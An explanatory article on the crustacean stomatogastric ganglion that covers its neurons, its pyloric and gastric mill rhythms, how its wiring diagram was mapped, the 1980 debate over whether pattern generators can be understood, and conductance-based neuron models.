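# The crustacean stomatogastric ganglion and the limits of knowing a small circuit's parts

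## The ganglion, its neurons and its two rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs, lobsters and other decapod (ten-legged) crustaceans. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm is fast and continuous, and works the filter at the back of the stomach. The gastric mill rhythm is slower and occasional, and moves three teeth inside the stomach. Each comes from a central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input from outside. Circuits of the same kind underlie breathing and walking in vertebrates. By 2002, when Nusbaum and Beenhakker reviewed the crustacean system in *A small-systems approach to motor pattern generation*, about 15 laboratories had worked on it for some 30 years, and physiologists had identified every synapse among the ganglion's neurons.

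### The stomach and the nerves that move it

Many decapods only partly chew their food with their outer mouthparts. *Motor patterns in the stomatogastric ganglion* (Hartline and Maynard, 1975), a study of the spiny lobster *Panulirus argus*, repeats an old explanation that the animal needs to return to shelter soon after finding food. The food passes in strips and lumps down a short oesophagus into the cardiac sac, a storage chamber. (The name follows vertebrate anatomy; a lobster's heart lies behind its stomach.) The gastric mill then grinds the food, and the pylorus, the last compartment before the midgut, filters it.

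About 40 pairs of striated muscles do this work. Striated muscle moves limbs and jaws, whereas the human stomach has smooth muscle, which is controlled quite differently. Eve Marder of Brandeis University, who has worked on the ganglion since her doctoral thesis, says in Quanta Magazine's *Eve Marder on the Crucial Resilience of Neurons* that a crab's stomach has more in common with a person's mouth than with a person's stomach.

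The mill consists of a pair of serrated lateral teeth and a single medial tooth above and between them. The muscles pull on ossicles, small hard plates that pivot and carry the teeth. In the spiny lobster a chewing cycle took five to seven seconds. First the lateral teeth came together, probably clamping the food. Partway through that movement the medial tooth swung down and forward and rasped across the food. The lateral teeth then opened, and the medial tooth drew back. Hartline and Maynard called this description simplified, because the medial tooth sometimes cycled alone and its delay behind the lateral teeth varied from zero to three tenths of a cycle. Later researchers put endoscopes into live animals and saw two styles of chewing. *The role of the arthropod stomatogastric nervous system* (Ayali, 2009) describes both. In one, all three teeth close at once. In the other, the lateral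 and medial teeth move in succession to cut and grind.

Behind the mill, fine bristles sort the particles. In crayfish, according to *Mechanical properties, degree of sclerotisation and elemental composition of the gastric mill*, only the finest reach the midgut glands, and the coarse ones go on to the hindgut. The pyloric muscles contract in a wave from front to back that moves food towards the gut. When the electrical work began, Hartline and Maynard could find no study of what each of these muscles did. Twenty-five years later, the University of Hawaii's *Overview of the Stomatogastric Nervous System* (2000) still said that food was "apparently" sieved and possibly mixed with digestive juices.

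Four ganglia, or clumps of neurons, control the apparatus. In the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, the species used in much of the recent work, each of the two commissural ganglia has about 500 neurons, the oesophageal ganglion has 14 and the STG has 26 (White 2011, *Distinct Neuromuscular Patterns from a Single Motor Network*). The STG holds the circuits for both chewing and filtering. A single nerve, the stomatogastric nerve, joins it to the other three ganglia. This nerve brings in the axons (long output fibres) of at most 20 different projection neurons, cells that sit in one ganglion and act on another. Some of them start the gastric mill rhythm, and many release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave over seconds to hours. Two STG neurons send axons back up the same nerve, so the commissural ganglia receive an ongoing signal of the STG's activity. Motor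 nerves connect the STG to the stomach muscles.

### Electrical terms

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside normally negative. Ion channels are protein pores in the membrane that let charged atoms such as sodium, potassium or calcium through. Many open or close according to the voltage, others when a chemical binds to them. Conductance measures how easily current passes. For one type of channel the current is

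I = g × (V − E),

where g is the conductance at that moment, V is the membrane voltage and E is the voltage at which the flow of those ions would reverse. The value of g rises as channels open, up to a ceiling called the maximal conductance, which reflects how many channels of that type the cell has. Two neurons can therefore have the same types of channel and behave differently, because they have them in different amounts.

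A spike is a jump in voltage that lasts a few thousandths of a second and travels along the axon. A burst is a group of spikes followed by silence. When a motor neuron fires a burst, it excites the muscle it supplies, and the muscle contracts.

Neurons affect each other at two types of synapse. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that opens channels in the next, which excites or inhibits it. Chemical synapses between STG neurons are inhibitory, although the same neurons excite the muscles. At an electrical synapse, channels connect the insides of two cells, and current flowing through them tends to make the cells' voltages rise and fall together.

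Phase is the point in a cycle at which an event occurs, expressed as a fraction of the period from 0 to 1. If a cycle lasts one second and a neuron starts its burst 0.4 seconds in, the burst starts at a phase of 0.4. If the rhythm slows to a two-second period and the burst starts at 0.8 seconds, the delay has doubled but the phase is still 0.4. Phase describes the order and proportions of a rhythm separately from its speed.

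### The cells and their number

Every neuron in the two circuits is an identified neuron, meaning that researchers can recognise the same cell type in every animal of the species. Most are named after the muscles they drive or the region where those muscles lie. According to White, 22 neurons of 13 types take part in one or both rhythms in *C. borealis*.

| Type | Full name | Copies in *C. borealis* | What it does |
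|---|---|---|---|
| AB | anterior burster | 1 | Interneuron; fires with PD and helps set the pyloric pace |
| PD | pyloric dilator | 2 | Appears to open the entrance to the pylorus |
| LP | lateral pyloric | 1 | Opposes the PD muscles |
| PY | pyloric | 5 | Contracts muscles behind the entrance |
| VD | ventricular dilator | 1 | Drives a muscle in front of the pylorus; active in both rhythms |
| IC | inferior cardiac | 1 | Drives another muscle in front of the pylorus; active in both rhythms |
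| LG | lateral gastric | 1 | Closes the lateral teeth |
| MG | medial gastric | 1 | Fires in the same part of the chewing cycle as LG |
| GM | gastric mill | 4 | Pulls the medial tooth down and forward |
| DG | dorsal gastric | 1 | Draws the medial tooth back |
| LPG | lateral posterior gastric | 2 | Opens the lateral teeth in spiny lobsters; counts as pyloric in this crab |
| Int1 | interneuron 1 | 1 | Interneuron; fires while the teeth draw back |
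| AM | anterior median | 1 | Fires while the teeth draw back |

AB and Int1 act only on other neurons, and only they send axons back to the commissural ganglia. The rest are motor neurons. They also form synapses on one another inside the STG, so several of the cells that carry the rhythm to the muscles also help generate it. In larger nervous systems, separate cells usually generate the rhythm and carry it to the muscles.

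Published counts of the ganglion's neurons differ, partly because species differ. Kilman and Marder (1996), in *Ultrastructure of the Stomatogastric Ganglion Neuropil of the Crab, Cancer-borealis*, counted 25 or 26 neurons in the crab, four or five fewer than in lobsters, and *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* gives a range of 26 to 30 across species. Counts also differ between individuals. In the American lobster, *Homarus americanus*, most neuron types have a fixed number of copies, but one animal may have three PY neurons and another seven, and the number of GM neurons varies from six to nine. Some cells also belong to neither circuit. Bucher Lab's *The Homarus americanus STG Guide* lists six such cells in the American lobster, all either silent or inhibited in time with an oesophageal rhythm, and puts AM outside the pyloric circuit because it innervates cardiac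 sac muscles in that species.

The neurons' names have also changed. Early reports described four PD neurons in the crab. In *The innervation of the pyloric region of the crab, Cancer borealis*, Hooper, O'Neil and colleagues traced the cells to their muscles and found that only two of them supplied the muscles that correspond to the lobster's PD muscles. The older lobster literature also uses different labels for the chewing neurons. Hartline and Maynard's LC is now LG, their GP is MG, their CP is DG, and, most confusingly, their LG pair is now LPG.

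### The two rhythms

The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second in *C. borealis* and has three phases, named after the main neurons active in each: PD, LP and PY. In the spiny lobster, AB and the two PD neurons burst together because strong electrical synapses connect AB and the PD neurons. After a pause of 100 to 200 milliseconds, LP fires, usually with IC, and the PY neurons start firing before or soon after LP stops. VD typically starts during the PY burst and continues into the next PD burst.

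The same sequence appears across the decapods. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports the first pyloric recordings from two more crabs, the Asian shore crab and the European green crab, and the rhythm was immediately recognisable in both. In the Asian shore crab, it had a period of 2.1 seconds at 21 °C in the animal shown, and its form stayed steady as long as the preparation was left undisturbed.

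The gastric mill rhythm alternates between protraction, when the teeth move into the food, and retraction, when they move back. Its period in *C. borealis* is six to ten seconds, according to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*. The rhythm occurs only when projection neurons in the commissural ganglia activate it. The gastric mill and pyloric circuits overlap. IC and VD fire in time with the pyloric rhythm and also alternate with LG during chewing, so neither neuron can be assigned to just one rhythm.

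### The ganglion in a dish

Physiologists favour the STG largely because they can record from nearly all of its neurons at once. The cell bodies are 25 to 120 micrometres across and lie around the edge of the ganglion, under a sheath that experimenters can remove. They can therefore put fine electrodes into several known neurons and record from them together for hours. Electrodes on the motor nerves pick up the other cells' spikes from outside. Each nerve contains only a few axons, each axon produces a spike of a characteristic size, and the neurons fire in a regular order, so experimenters can usually tell which neuron produced each spike.

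Experimenters identify a cell by comparing a recording from inside it with a recording from a nerve. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, identified GM neurons by matching spikes inside the cell with spikes on a nerve that carries GM axons. They then injected current to make the cell fire or fall silent, and checked that the nerve signal followed. Few preparations let experimenters test so directly whether they are recording from the same neuron that another laboratory recorded from in another animal.

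The system is also very convenient to study because it keeps working outside the body. After a dissection that took Hartline and Maynard up to six hours, the ganglion and its nerves continue to produce, in a dish of saline, the bursts that would have moved the stomach. With the muscles gone, the neurons receive no feedback from movement, so the rhythm must come from the nervous system itself. Experimenters can also control what the neurons are exposed to. For *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, researchers cut away the commissural ganglia of *C. borealis* and built a Vaseline wall around the STG so that they could bathe it in saline or crab blood separately from the rest of the preparation.

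The STG needs no rhythmic input, but it does depend on chemical input. The pyloric rhythm persists as long as the STG receives modulatory input from the commissural ganglia, so many experiments on the "isolated" STG leave all four ganglia connected. Blocking this input stops almost all bursting. Hartline and Maynard did see pyloric cycles in ganglia that they had cut off completely, but they usually had to stimulate the input nerve to bring the rhythm up to its speed in the animal, and they never obtained a full gastric mill rhythm that way.

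Activity in the motor nerves also doesn't perfectly predict how the stomach moves. Some muscles contract with every burst, but others relax so slowly that they hold a steady contraction while their motor neuron fires rhythmically. Nusbaum and Beenhakker report that the activity is comparable in the dish and in the intact animal, which supports using the isolated system to study how the rhythms arise. Ayali is more cautious about behaviour, noting that physiologists described the patterns in the dish before anyone had looked closely at the living stomach, and that it was still unclear in 2009 how many of those patterns an animal uses for feeding.

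### Parts, wiring and mechanism

Nusbaum and Beenhakker recall that researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s believed they could explain a behaviour once they had identified every neuron in its circuit and worked out the connections. They now have both for the STG. A wiring diagram lists which neurons connect to which and by what kind of synapse, but it does not give the strength of each connection, the number of channels of each type in each cell, or the way neuromodulators alter these quantities from one hour to the next. It also does not show whether two animals with the same rhythm must have the same values. Biologists call it degeneracy when different underlying structures or parameter sets produce similar output. A parameter set is one full list of the conductances and other values that specify a circuit. Because the STG is so small and accessible, researchers can investigate in practice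 what they need to know, beyond the parts and the wiring, to understand its mechanism.

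## How the wiring diagram was made and what it was expected to explain

Physiologists worked out most of the STG's wiring between 1966 and 1982, mainly in spiny lobsters. They recorded from pairs of neurons, filled neurons with dye, killed them one at a time and identified their transmitters. They needed all four methods because each can give misleading results in cases that another can resolve.

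### The first circuits

Donald Maynard of the University of Oregon developed the stomatogastric preparation as a model system for studying central pattern generators. In 1966 he and W. Burke reported electrical synapses and negative feedback in the ganglion of a mud crab, and in 1972 he described the lobster's circuits in *Simpler networks*. By then a second laboratory was also studying the ganglion. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Marder recalls that her thesis supervisor, Allen Selverston of the University of California, San Diego, spent the summer of 1970 with Maynard in Bermuda. Selverston brought the preparation home and worked on nothing else after that.

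Selverston and his colleague Brian Mulloney published three papers on the gastric mill circuit in 1974, covering the lateral teeth, the medial tooth and how the two are coordinated. Maynard and Selverston followed with a paper on the pyloric circuit in 1975. *Welcome to the STG Library*, a bibliography from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also lists a fifth paper in the series, Mulloney's 1977 account of how the gastric mill and pyloric circuits are coordinated.

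Mulloney and Selverston's paper on the lateral teeth describes six neurons of the Pacific spiny lobster, *Panulirus interruptus*. They put electrodes inside five of them. LG and MG, which fire together, share an electrical synapse and inhibit each other. The two LPG neurons, which open the teeth, are also electrically coupled. LG and MG both inhibit the LPG neurons, which inhibit only MG in return. Int1 inhibits LG and MG, and both inhibit it. The sixth cell, a second interneuron that appeared to excite Int1, is not in White's later inventory of the crab's ganglion.

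Mulloney and Selverston used these connections to form hypotheses about how the chewing rhythm arises. They had found no evidence that any of the six neurons was an endogenous burster, a cell that can produce bursts by itself, so their explanation had to rely heavily on the connections. For example, mutual inhibition between Int1 and LG would help the two cells fire alternately, as they do during chewing.

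### Recording from two cells at once

The basic test for a connection is to put an electrode in each of two neurons, pass current into the first, and record the voltage of the second. If a chemical synapse joins them, a small voltage change, usually negative in the STG, appears in the second neuron a short, constant time after each spike in the first. If an electrical synapse joins them, a steady voltage change spreads from one cell to the other without any spikes, normally in either direction.

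Experiments can miss real connections between neurons. In 1972 Mulloney and Selverston reported in *Science* that antidromic spikes, which travel backwards along the axon towards the cell body, failed to reveal interactions they already knew existed. STG neurons can also release transmitter without firing spikes, the subject of Jonathan Raper's 1979 thesis at San Diego, so an experimenter who looks only for responses to spikes will miss some of the neurons' effects on each other.

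A positive result can also mislead, because a third cell may have relayed the signal. One standard check is to raise the calcium concentration of the saline, which makes neurons harder to excite. A relay cell then tends not to fire, leaving only the direct connections. Selverston's 1980 article on pattern generators cites work on this test in a pond snail. But the test works only when the relay depends on spikes. Signals can cross electrical synapses without spikes, and strong electrical synapses join the pyloric circuit's pacemaker cells.

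Experimenters must also know which cells they are recording from. Jim Weimann, a doctoral student, spent several months looking for the gastric mill rhythm in *Cancer borealis*, then told Marder that the crab had no gastric mill neurons because every cell he found seemed to fire in time with the pyloric rhythm. She told him to record from the gastric mill muscles and the cell bodies at the same time, and he found that many gastric mill neurons fire in time with the pyloric rhythm. He had been classifying cells by their rhythm, but some cells take part in both rhythms.

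### Filling cells with dye

Recordings do not show where two cells meet. In 1968 Antony Stretton and Edward Kravitz published a way of injecting dye into a neuron through an electrode. The dye spreads into the neuron's branches and shows its shape. Selverston was using the technique on small circuits by the early 1970s.

Current methods for tracing a neuron's branches are laborious. For *Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion*, researchers identified each cell electrically, filled it with the fluorescent dye Lucifer yellow and strengthened the signal with antibodies. They then photographed the cell in slices about half a micrometre apart, stitched the images together with software and traced the branches by hand.

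A dye fill shows where a neuron could make contact with others, but two branches can lie side by side without a synapse between them. Real synapses can also be hard to find. Cabirol-Pol and colleagues developed a method that combined light microscopy with electron microscopy, which can resolve the synapse itself. They reported in 2002 that the release sites behind one known interaction between two lobster neurons were rare and far apart.

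Dye fills have also revealed possible contacts missing from the diagram. The anterior gastric receptor (AGR) is a sensory neuron that responds to a stomach muscle. Its cell body lies in a nerve behind the STG, and its axon runs forward through the ganglion to the commissural ganglia. Physiologists thought that the axon made no contacts in the STG. More than 30 years after the wiring was supposed to be largely known, Goeritz, Bowers and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropilar Projections of the Anterior Gastric Receptor Neuron in the Stomatogastric Ganglion*, filled the neuron in crabs and found that it has branches there. These branches come close to motor neurons or to incoming fibres, but the anatomy cannot show whether the possible contacts do anything.

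### Killing one cell to test a connection

In 1979 John Miller and Selverston found a way to remove a single neuron from the working circuit by injecting it with a fluorescent dye and shining light on it until it died. Heitler and Fraser (1989) explain in *In Situ Dye-Visualization and Photoinactivation Using an Epifluorescent Compound Microscope* that a brief exposure to light makes a neuron filled with the same dye visible without harming it, while a longer exposure kills only that neuron.

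Judith Eisen and Marder used the technique on the electrically coupled AB and PD neurons in the early 1980s. After each LP spike, electrodes in AB and PD both recorded a brief drop in voltage, a sign of inhibition.

LP might have inhibited both types of cell. It might also have inhibited only one, with the signal leaking into the other through the electrical synapse. The size of the leak depends on two conductances. If g_c is the conductance of the electrical synapse and g_AB is that of the rest of AB's membrane, a steady voltage change in PD produces a change in AB of

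ΔV_AB = ΔV_PD × g_c / (g_c + g_AB).

Suppose g_c is three times g_AB. A 4-millivolt drop in PD then causes a 3-millivolt drop in AB, even though LP has no synapse onto AB. On the recording, the drop in AB looks much like weak direct inhibition.

The same problem arises in the other direction. When AB and PD fire together, LP is inhibited, and the inhibition may come from AB, from PD or from both. Three possibilities in each direction give nine possible circuits. Marder (2015) says in *Understanding Brains* that she and Eisen realised "to our horror" that all nine were consistent with their recordings.

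Killing cells can distinguish between the nine possibilities. If an experimenter kills both PD neurons, makes LP fire, and still sees inhibition in AB, LP must act on AB by another route, most simply a direct synapse. If the inhibition disappears, it had come through PD. To test the other direction, the experimenter can kill AB and see whether PD still inhibits LP, or kill the PD neurons and see whether AB does. Eisen and Marder killed single neurons and pairs, and reported in 1982 that LP inhibits PD but not AB, and that AB and PD both inhibit the cells that fire after them.

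Marder concedes that the nine circuits might look equivalent to a first approximation. But the difference matters for explaining how LP affects the rhythm, because LP can influence AB only through PD. Any change in PD, or in its electrical synapse with AB, will change how strongly LP affects AB.

Killing a cell alters the neurons that remain. Scott Hooper, working in Marder's laboratory, found that AB bursts faster in isolation than when it is attached to the PD and VD neurons, which slow it down. Killing the PD neurons can therefore show whether a synapse exists, but the surviving cells no longer fire as they do in the intact circuit. Experimenters also cannot restore the dead neuron to check that the original behaviour returns.

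### Identifying the transmitters

For her doctorate, Marder set out to find the transmitter of every motor neuron in the ganglion. She began by applying every candidate chemical she could buy, and each one changed the pyloric rhythm in a different way. She learned little from this about which chemicals the STG neurons themselves release, because a substance in the saline reaches every cell at once and can mimic chemicals that normally arrive from elsewhere.

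She then tested single neurons. She identified each one electrically, cut it out, froze it in its own small glass tube and measured its choline acetyltransferase, the enzyme that makes the transmitter acetylcholine. The signal from one neuron was small, so she ran as many empty samples as neurons, usually 10 to 15, and accepted a result only if it was clearly above the highest reading from an empty sample. Several types of neuron, including PD, gave strong signals, and others consistently gave none.

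The stomach muscles provided a second test. Acetylcholine made the muscles supplied by PD contract, and curare, which blocks acetylcholine receptors, blocked their response to nerve stimulation. The muscles supplied by neurons without the enzyme contracted in response to glutamate, which researchers have since confirmed as those neurons' transmitter. By 1976 she had published the evidence for acetylcholine. But a synapse's transmitter alone does not show whether the synapse excites or inhibits, because that depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

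In 1984 Marder and Eisen reported that electrically coupled pyloric neurons use different transmitters. This let them separate the effects of AB and PD without killing either neuron, because the drug picrotoxin blocks the inhibition that AB produces and leaves PD's. They wanted to know how much of the combined inhibition of LP came from each, but the answer changed with every experiment. Picrotoxin sometimes removed almost all of the inhibition and sometimes very little. They eventually realised that the proportions vary with the state of the system. They could establish which neurons inhibited LP, but there was no single figure for how much each contributed.

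### What the diagram includes and omits

The connections among the three cell types in the worked example fit into a small table called a connectivity matrix, with a row for each sending cell and a column for each receiving cell.

| From | To AB | To PD | To LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | – | electrical | inhibits |
| PD | electrical | electrical, between the two PD neurons | inhibits |
| LP | no direct synapse | inhibits | – |

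The full diagram does the same for all the neurons, which rules out many explanations. For instance, no account of the pyloric rhythm can rely on a direct synapse from LP to AB.

The wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. It usually draws all electrical synapses with the same symbol. In the crab, however, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, the electrical synapses between PD neurons are strong, those between PY neurons are weaker, and most of those between different cell types are much weaker than the one between AB and PD. The diagram also omits how quickly each synapse acts and how much it weakens with repeated use, although AB and PD inhibit LP over different time courses and LP's firing depends on the mixture. It leaves out ion channels, so it doesn't show which cells can burst by themselves. It also leaves out the neuromodulators,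 of which Nusbaum and Beenhakker count more than 15 in the nerve endings that enter the ganglion.

An early simulation tested how well the wiring diagram, with numerical values added, could reproduce the pyloric rhythm. Daniel Hartline's *Pattern generation in the lobster (Panulirus) stomatogastric ganglion. II. Pyloric network simulation* (1979) models three units: LP, PY and a combined PD/AB. Hartline calculated most of the values from experiments and estimated the rest, without adjusting them to fit the rhythm. The first run produced the bursts in the right order, PD, LP and then PY, with the observed gap between PD and LP. It also produced a substantial PY burst, which an earlier model had failed to simulate properly.

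This is good evidence that the physiologists had found the main connections, but weaker evidence that the connections explain the rhythm, because the model also needed measured properties of the cells and synapses. The model treated AB and PD as one unit, three years before Eisen and Marder separated the connections of AB from those of PD.

### Selverston's doubts

Selverston knew the circuit as well as anyone, but in *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (1980) he judged that the techniques of the day were unlikely ever to give a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. His main reason was that researchers could not identify and characterise all the interneurons in a circuit. If some cells are unknown, a connection that seems direct may pass through one of them, and a rhythm may originate in a cell that nobody has recorded.

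He also criticised the way the field reasoned. Researchers described circuits in detail but had few analytical tools beyond models that reproduced the observed behaviour. The descriptions usually lacked the depth needed to test a specific model, so researchers made up explanations afterwards to fit the case, and these usually proved wrong. He thought models had added little because they made too many assumptions, and he blamed this more on the experimenters' incomplete data than on the simulations. That judgement seems harsh in the case of Hartline's model, which used measured values and got the order of the bursts right.

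Selverston proposed a strategy with three steps:

1. Identify and characterise each element of the network.
2. Specify the synaptic connections between the elements.
3. Use the connectivity matrix to analyse the nonlinear properties and interactions of the synapses.

A synapse is nonlinear when its effect is not proportional to its input. For example, twice as many spikes may produce much less than twice as much inhibition.

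The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries by other researchers. Peter Getting, who studied the swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia*, took the opposite position in his title, *Central pattern generators can be understood*. C. R. S. Kaneko, who had worked on the feeding circuit of a snail, wrote *A practical approach to understanding central pattern generators*. Grillner (1980), in *Can mammalian pattern generators be understood?*, asked the question about animals with far larger circuits. J. V. Luco wrote about sensory input, which an isolated ganglion lacks. Two others, including *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980), discussed the problem in terms of neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. Székely (1980), in *Particulars and principles of nervous activity*, discussed how the details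 of single circuits relate to general rules. Selverston titled his reply *Toward understanding central pattern generators*.

Getting's later work complicated his optimistic title. During the 1980s he developed the idea that sensory and other inputs can reconfigure a circuit so that the same neurons produce different outputs. A researcher might therefore explain one of a circuit's patterns completely and still have to explain the others.

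Selverston's main obstacle largely did not apply to the STG, because it has so few interneurons. Identification, the first half of step one, is therefore complete for the cells inside the ganglion. Characterising them has taken much longer, since it includes measuring their ion channels. Researchers have also had to separately trace the projection neurons that act on the ganglion. Step two was nearly complete by 1982, and Nusbaum and Beenhakker could treat it as finished 20 years later, although the AGR neuron's possible contacts show that the circuit's boundary was still open to revision.

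Step three is unfinished. In 2005, 25 years after Selverston's article, Pierre Rabbah and Farzan Nadim were still testing whether the changing strength of the pyloric synapses sets the phase at which neurons fire, and they concluded that it does not determine the proper phase. In a review from the same year, *Invertebrate Central Pattern Generation Moves along*, Marder, Bucher and colleagues wrote that neuroscience had "only a rudimentary understanding" of how cellular mechanisms give rise to circuit function.

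## How cells and synapses produce the pyloric rhythm

Selverston's third step, the analysis of how cells and synapses interact, has gone furthest for the pyloric rhythm. AB sets the pace, and together with the PD neurons it inhibits LP and the PY neurons, which fire as the inhibition wears off. By about 1980 this account explained the order of the bursts fairly well, but not why each neuron keeps its place in the cycle when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. That question is still partly open.

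### One cycle

AB starts the cycle and needs no rhythmic input to do so. Its voltage climbs slowly until it fires a burst, then drops and climbs again. As it climbs, current flows through the electrical synapses into the two PD neurons, and all three cells, called the pacemaker group, burst together. Their spikes do not begin at exactly the same moment. In the American lobster, AB starts spiking well before PD, according to Bucher Lab.

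AB and PD both inhibit LP and the PY neurons, AB with glutamate and PD with acetylcholine. Some of this inhibition is graded, meaning that the sending cell can release transmitter without spiking, in an amount that depends on its voltage. The inhibition therefore follows the slow rise and fall of the pacemaker's voltage, and LP and the PY neurons stay silent while the inhibition is strong.

When the pacemaker burst ends, the inhibition fades, and both types of neuron recover and fire a burst, a response called post-inhibitory rebound. LP recovers sooner and fires first. The PY neurons then fire and inhibit LP, which ends its burst. LP also inhibits the PY neurons, but Miller and Selverston reported in 1982 that this synapse is weak, whereas the one from PY to LP is fairly strong. LP therefore does little to stop the PY neurons from ending its burst. The next pacemaker burst silences the PY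 neurons, and the cycle repeats.

LP also inhibits the PD neurons, and *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* describes this as the only feedback to the pacemaker group from the neurons that follow it. The rhythm can continue without this feedback, but Nadim (2011) reported that the period became more variable when experimenters hyperpolarised LP (made its inside more negative) so that it no longer affected PD. *Tonic 5nM DA Stabilizes Neuronal Output by Enabling Bidirectional Activity-Dependent Regulation* explains that LP's inhibition also slows the pacemaker when the rhythm speeds up, provided that the inhibition arrives at the right point in the cycle.

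LP depends on the pacemaker far more than the reverse. In *Short-term synaptic dynamics control the activity phase of neurons*, Martinez, Anwar and colleagues (2019) used picrotoxin to block the inhibition LP receives from AB and the PY neurons, and LP stopped bursting regularly.

### Rebound after inhibition

The hyperpolarisation-activated inward current, I_H, is one of two currents that largely determine when a neuron fires after inhibition. It flows through channels that open slowly while the cell is hyperpolarised. When the inhibition stops, these channels take time to close, so current keeps flowing in and pushes the voltage up towards the firing threshold.

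The transient potassium current, I_A, delays the rebound burst, whereas I_H strengthens it and brings it forward, as Anwar, Martinez and colleagues summarise in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022). I_A channels inactivate, or stop conducting, at less negative voltages, and hyperpolarisation makes them available again. As the voltage rises after inhibition, they open briefly and let potassium out, which slows the cell's return to firing. How much of each current flows depends on the strength, duration and history of the inhibition.

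LP can rebound without the rest of the circuit. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* isolated LP, hyperpolarised it with injected current for ten seconds, and measured how long it took to fire its first spike after the current stopped.

Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response*, applied caesium to the whole STG of *C. borealis* to block I_H, which removed most of the current in the neurons they tested. At 11 °C the rhythm slowed from 1.2 to 0.9 cycles per second, and LP fired at an earlier phase. If I_H brings the rebound forward, blocking it should have made LP fire later. But caesium also reached the pacemaker and lengthened the period, which lowers LP's phase even if its delay in seconds stays the same, so the finding does not rule out the usual account.

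### The equation for a neuron

A conductance-based model computes a neuron's voltage from its ion channels and synapses. For a neuron treated as a single compartment with one voltage throughout, the equation is

C × dV/dt = −Σ g_i × m_i^p × h_i^q × (V − E_i) − I_syn + I_ext.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the membrane voltage, t is time, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes.
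- C is the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount. With a capacitance of 1 nanofarad, a net current of 1 nanoampere changes the voltage by 1 millivolt per millisecond.
- Σ means that the terms for all types of channel are added together, and i labels the type.
- g_i is the maximal conductance of channel type i.
- m_i is activation and h_i is inactivation. Both run from 0 to 1. Activation rises as channels open, and h_i falls as they inactivate.
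- p and q are whole numbers that represent how many gates of each kind a channel has. They can differ between channel types.
- E_i is the voltage at which the current through those channels reverses.
- I_syn is the total current through the neuron's synapses.
- I_ext is any current that an experimenter injects.

The product g_i × m_i^p × h_i^q is the conductance at a given moment. If a sodium channel has p = 3, q = 1, m = 0.5 and h = 0.8, then m³ × h = 0.5³ × 0.8 = 0.1, so the sodium conductance is a tenth of its maximum.

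Each gate takes time to respond to the voltage. For activation,

τ_m × dm/dt = m_∞(V) − m,

where m_∞ is the value that m would eventually reach if the voltage stayed constant, and τ_m is the time constant, which sets how quickly it gets there. Inactivation follows an equation of the same form. The voltage changes the gates, the gates change the currents, and the currents change the voltage. This loop is why modellers usually have to simulate a neuron to find out how it will behave.

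Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) gave each model neuron nine currents in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*. The table lists the currents and their reversal voltages in that model.

| Current | Reversal voltage | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium, I_Na | +30 mV | Produces the rapid rise of each spike |
| Delayed rectifier potassium, I_Kd | −80 mV | Ends each spike |
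| Transient calcium, I_CaT | varies with calcium | Adds a brief push at the start of a burst |
| Slow calcium, I_CaS | varies with calcium | Sustains the raised voltage during a burst |
| Calcium-dependent potassium, I_KCa | −80 mV | Grows as calcium enters the cell and helps end the burst |
| Transient potassium, I_A | −80 mV | Delays firing after inhibition |
| Hyperpolarisation-activated, I_H | −20 mV | Brings the cell back up after inhibition |
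| Leak, I_leak | −50 mV | Pulls the voltage towards a resting level at all times |
| Neuromodulator-activated, I_MI | −10 mV | Helps AB burst |

These jobs are simplifications, because each current's share of the total changes during the cycle. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, plotted the shares for a bursting model neuron. I_KCa made up a large part of the total outward current when that total was about 2.5 nanoamperes, and a smaller part at another moment when it was about 4. A current's effect is also not proportional to its size. When Alonso and Marder lowered the sodium conductance, one model neuron kept bursting normally until the conductance had fallen to about 85 per cent of its original value, then switched abruptly to bursts of a single spike.

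The table also helps explain why AB bursts by itself and LP does not. In AB, inward currents, including I_MI, raise the voltage until the cell fires. Calcium enters during the burst and increases I_KCa, which lowers the voltage, and the cycle restarts as the calcium clears. *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* describes this pacemaking as a balance between I_MI and I_KCa. LP also has I_MI, but its outward currents are too large for I_MI to make it oscillate. AB's bursting therefore depends on the chemicals that activate I_MI, which helps explain why blocking modulatory input to the ganglion stops almost all bursting.

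### Fast and slow inhibition

The usual model of a chemical synapse has a similar form:

I_syn = g_s × s × (V_post − E_s).

Here g_s is the maximal conductance of the synapse, or its strength, V_post is the voltage of the receiving cell, and E_s is the synapse's reversal voltage. The variable s runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the synapse is activated. It depends on the voltage of the sending cell, V_pre:

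τ_s × ds/dt = s_∞(V_pre) − s,

s_∞(V_pre) = 1 / (1 + exp((V_th − V_pre) / Δ)),

τ_s = (1 − s_∞(V_pre)) / k.

V_th is the voltage of the sending cell at which s_∞ reaches one half, Δ sets how steeply s_∞ rises around that voltage, and k is the rate at which transmitter separates from its receptors. Inhibition is graded in this model because s_∞ varies smoothly with V_pre.

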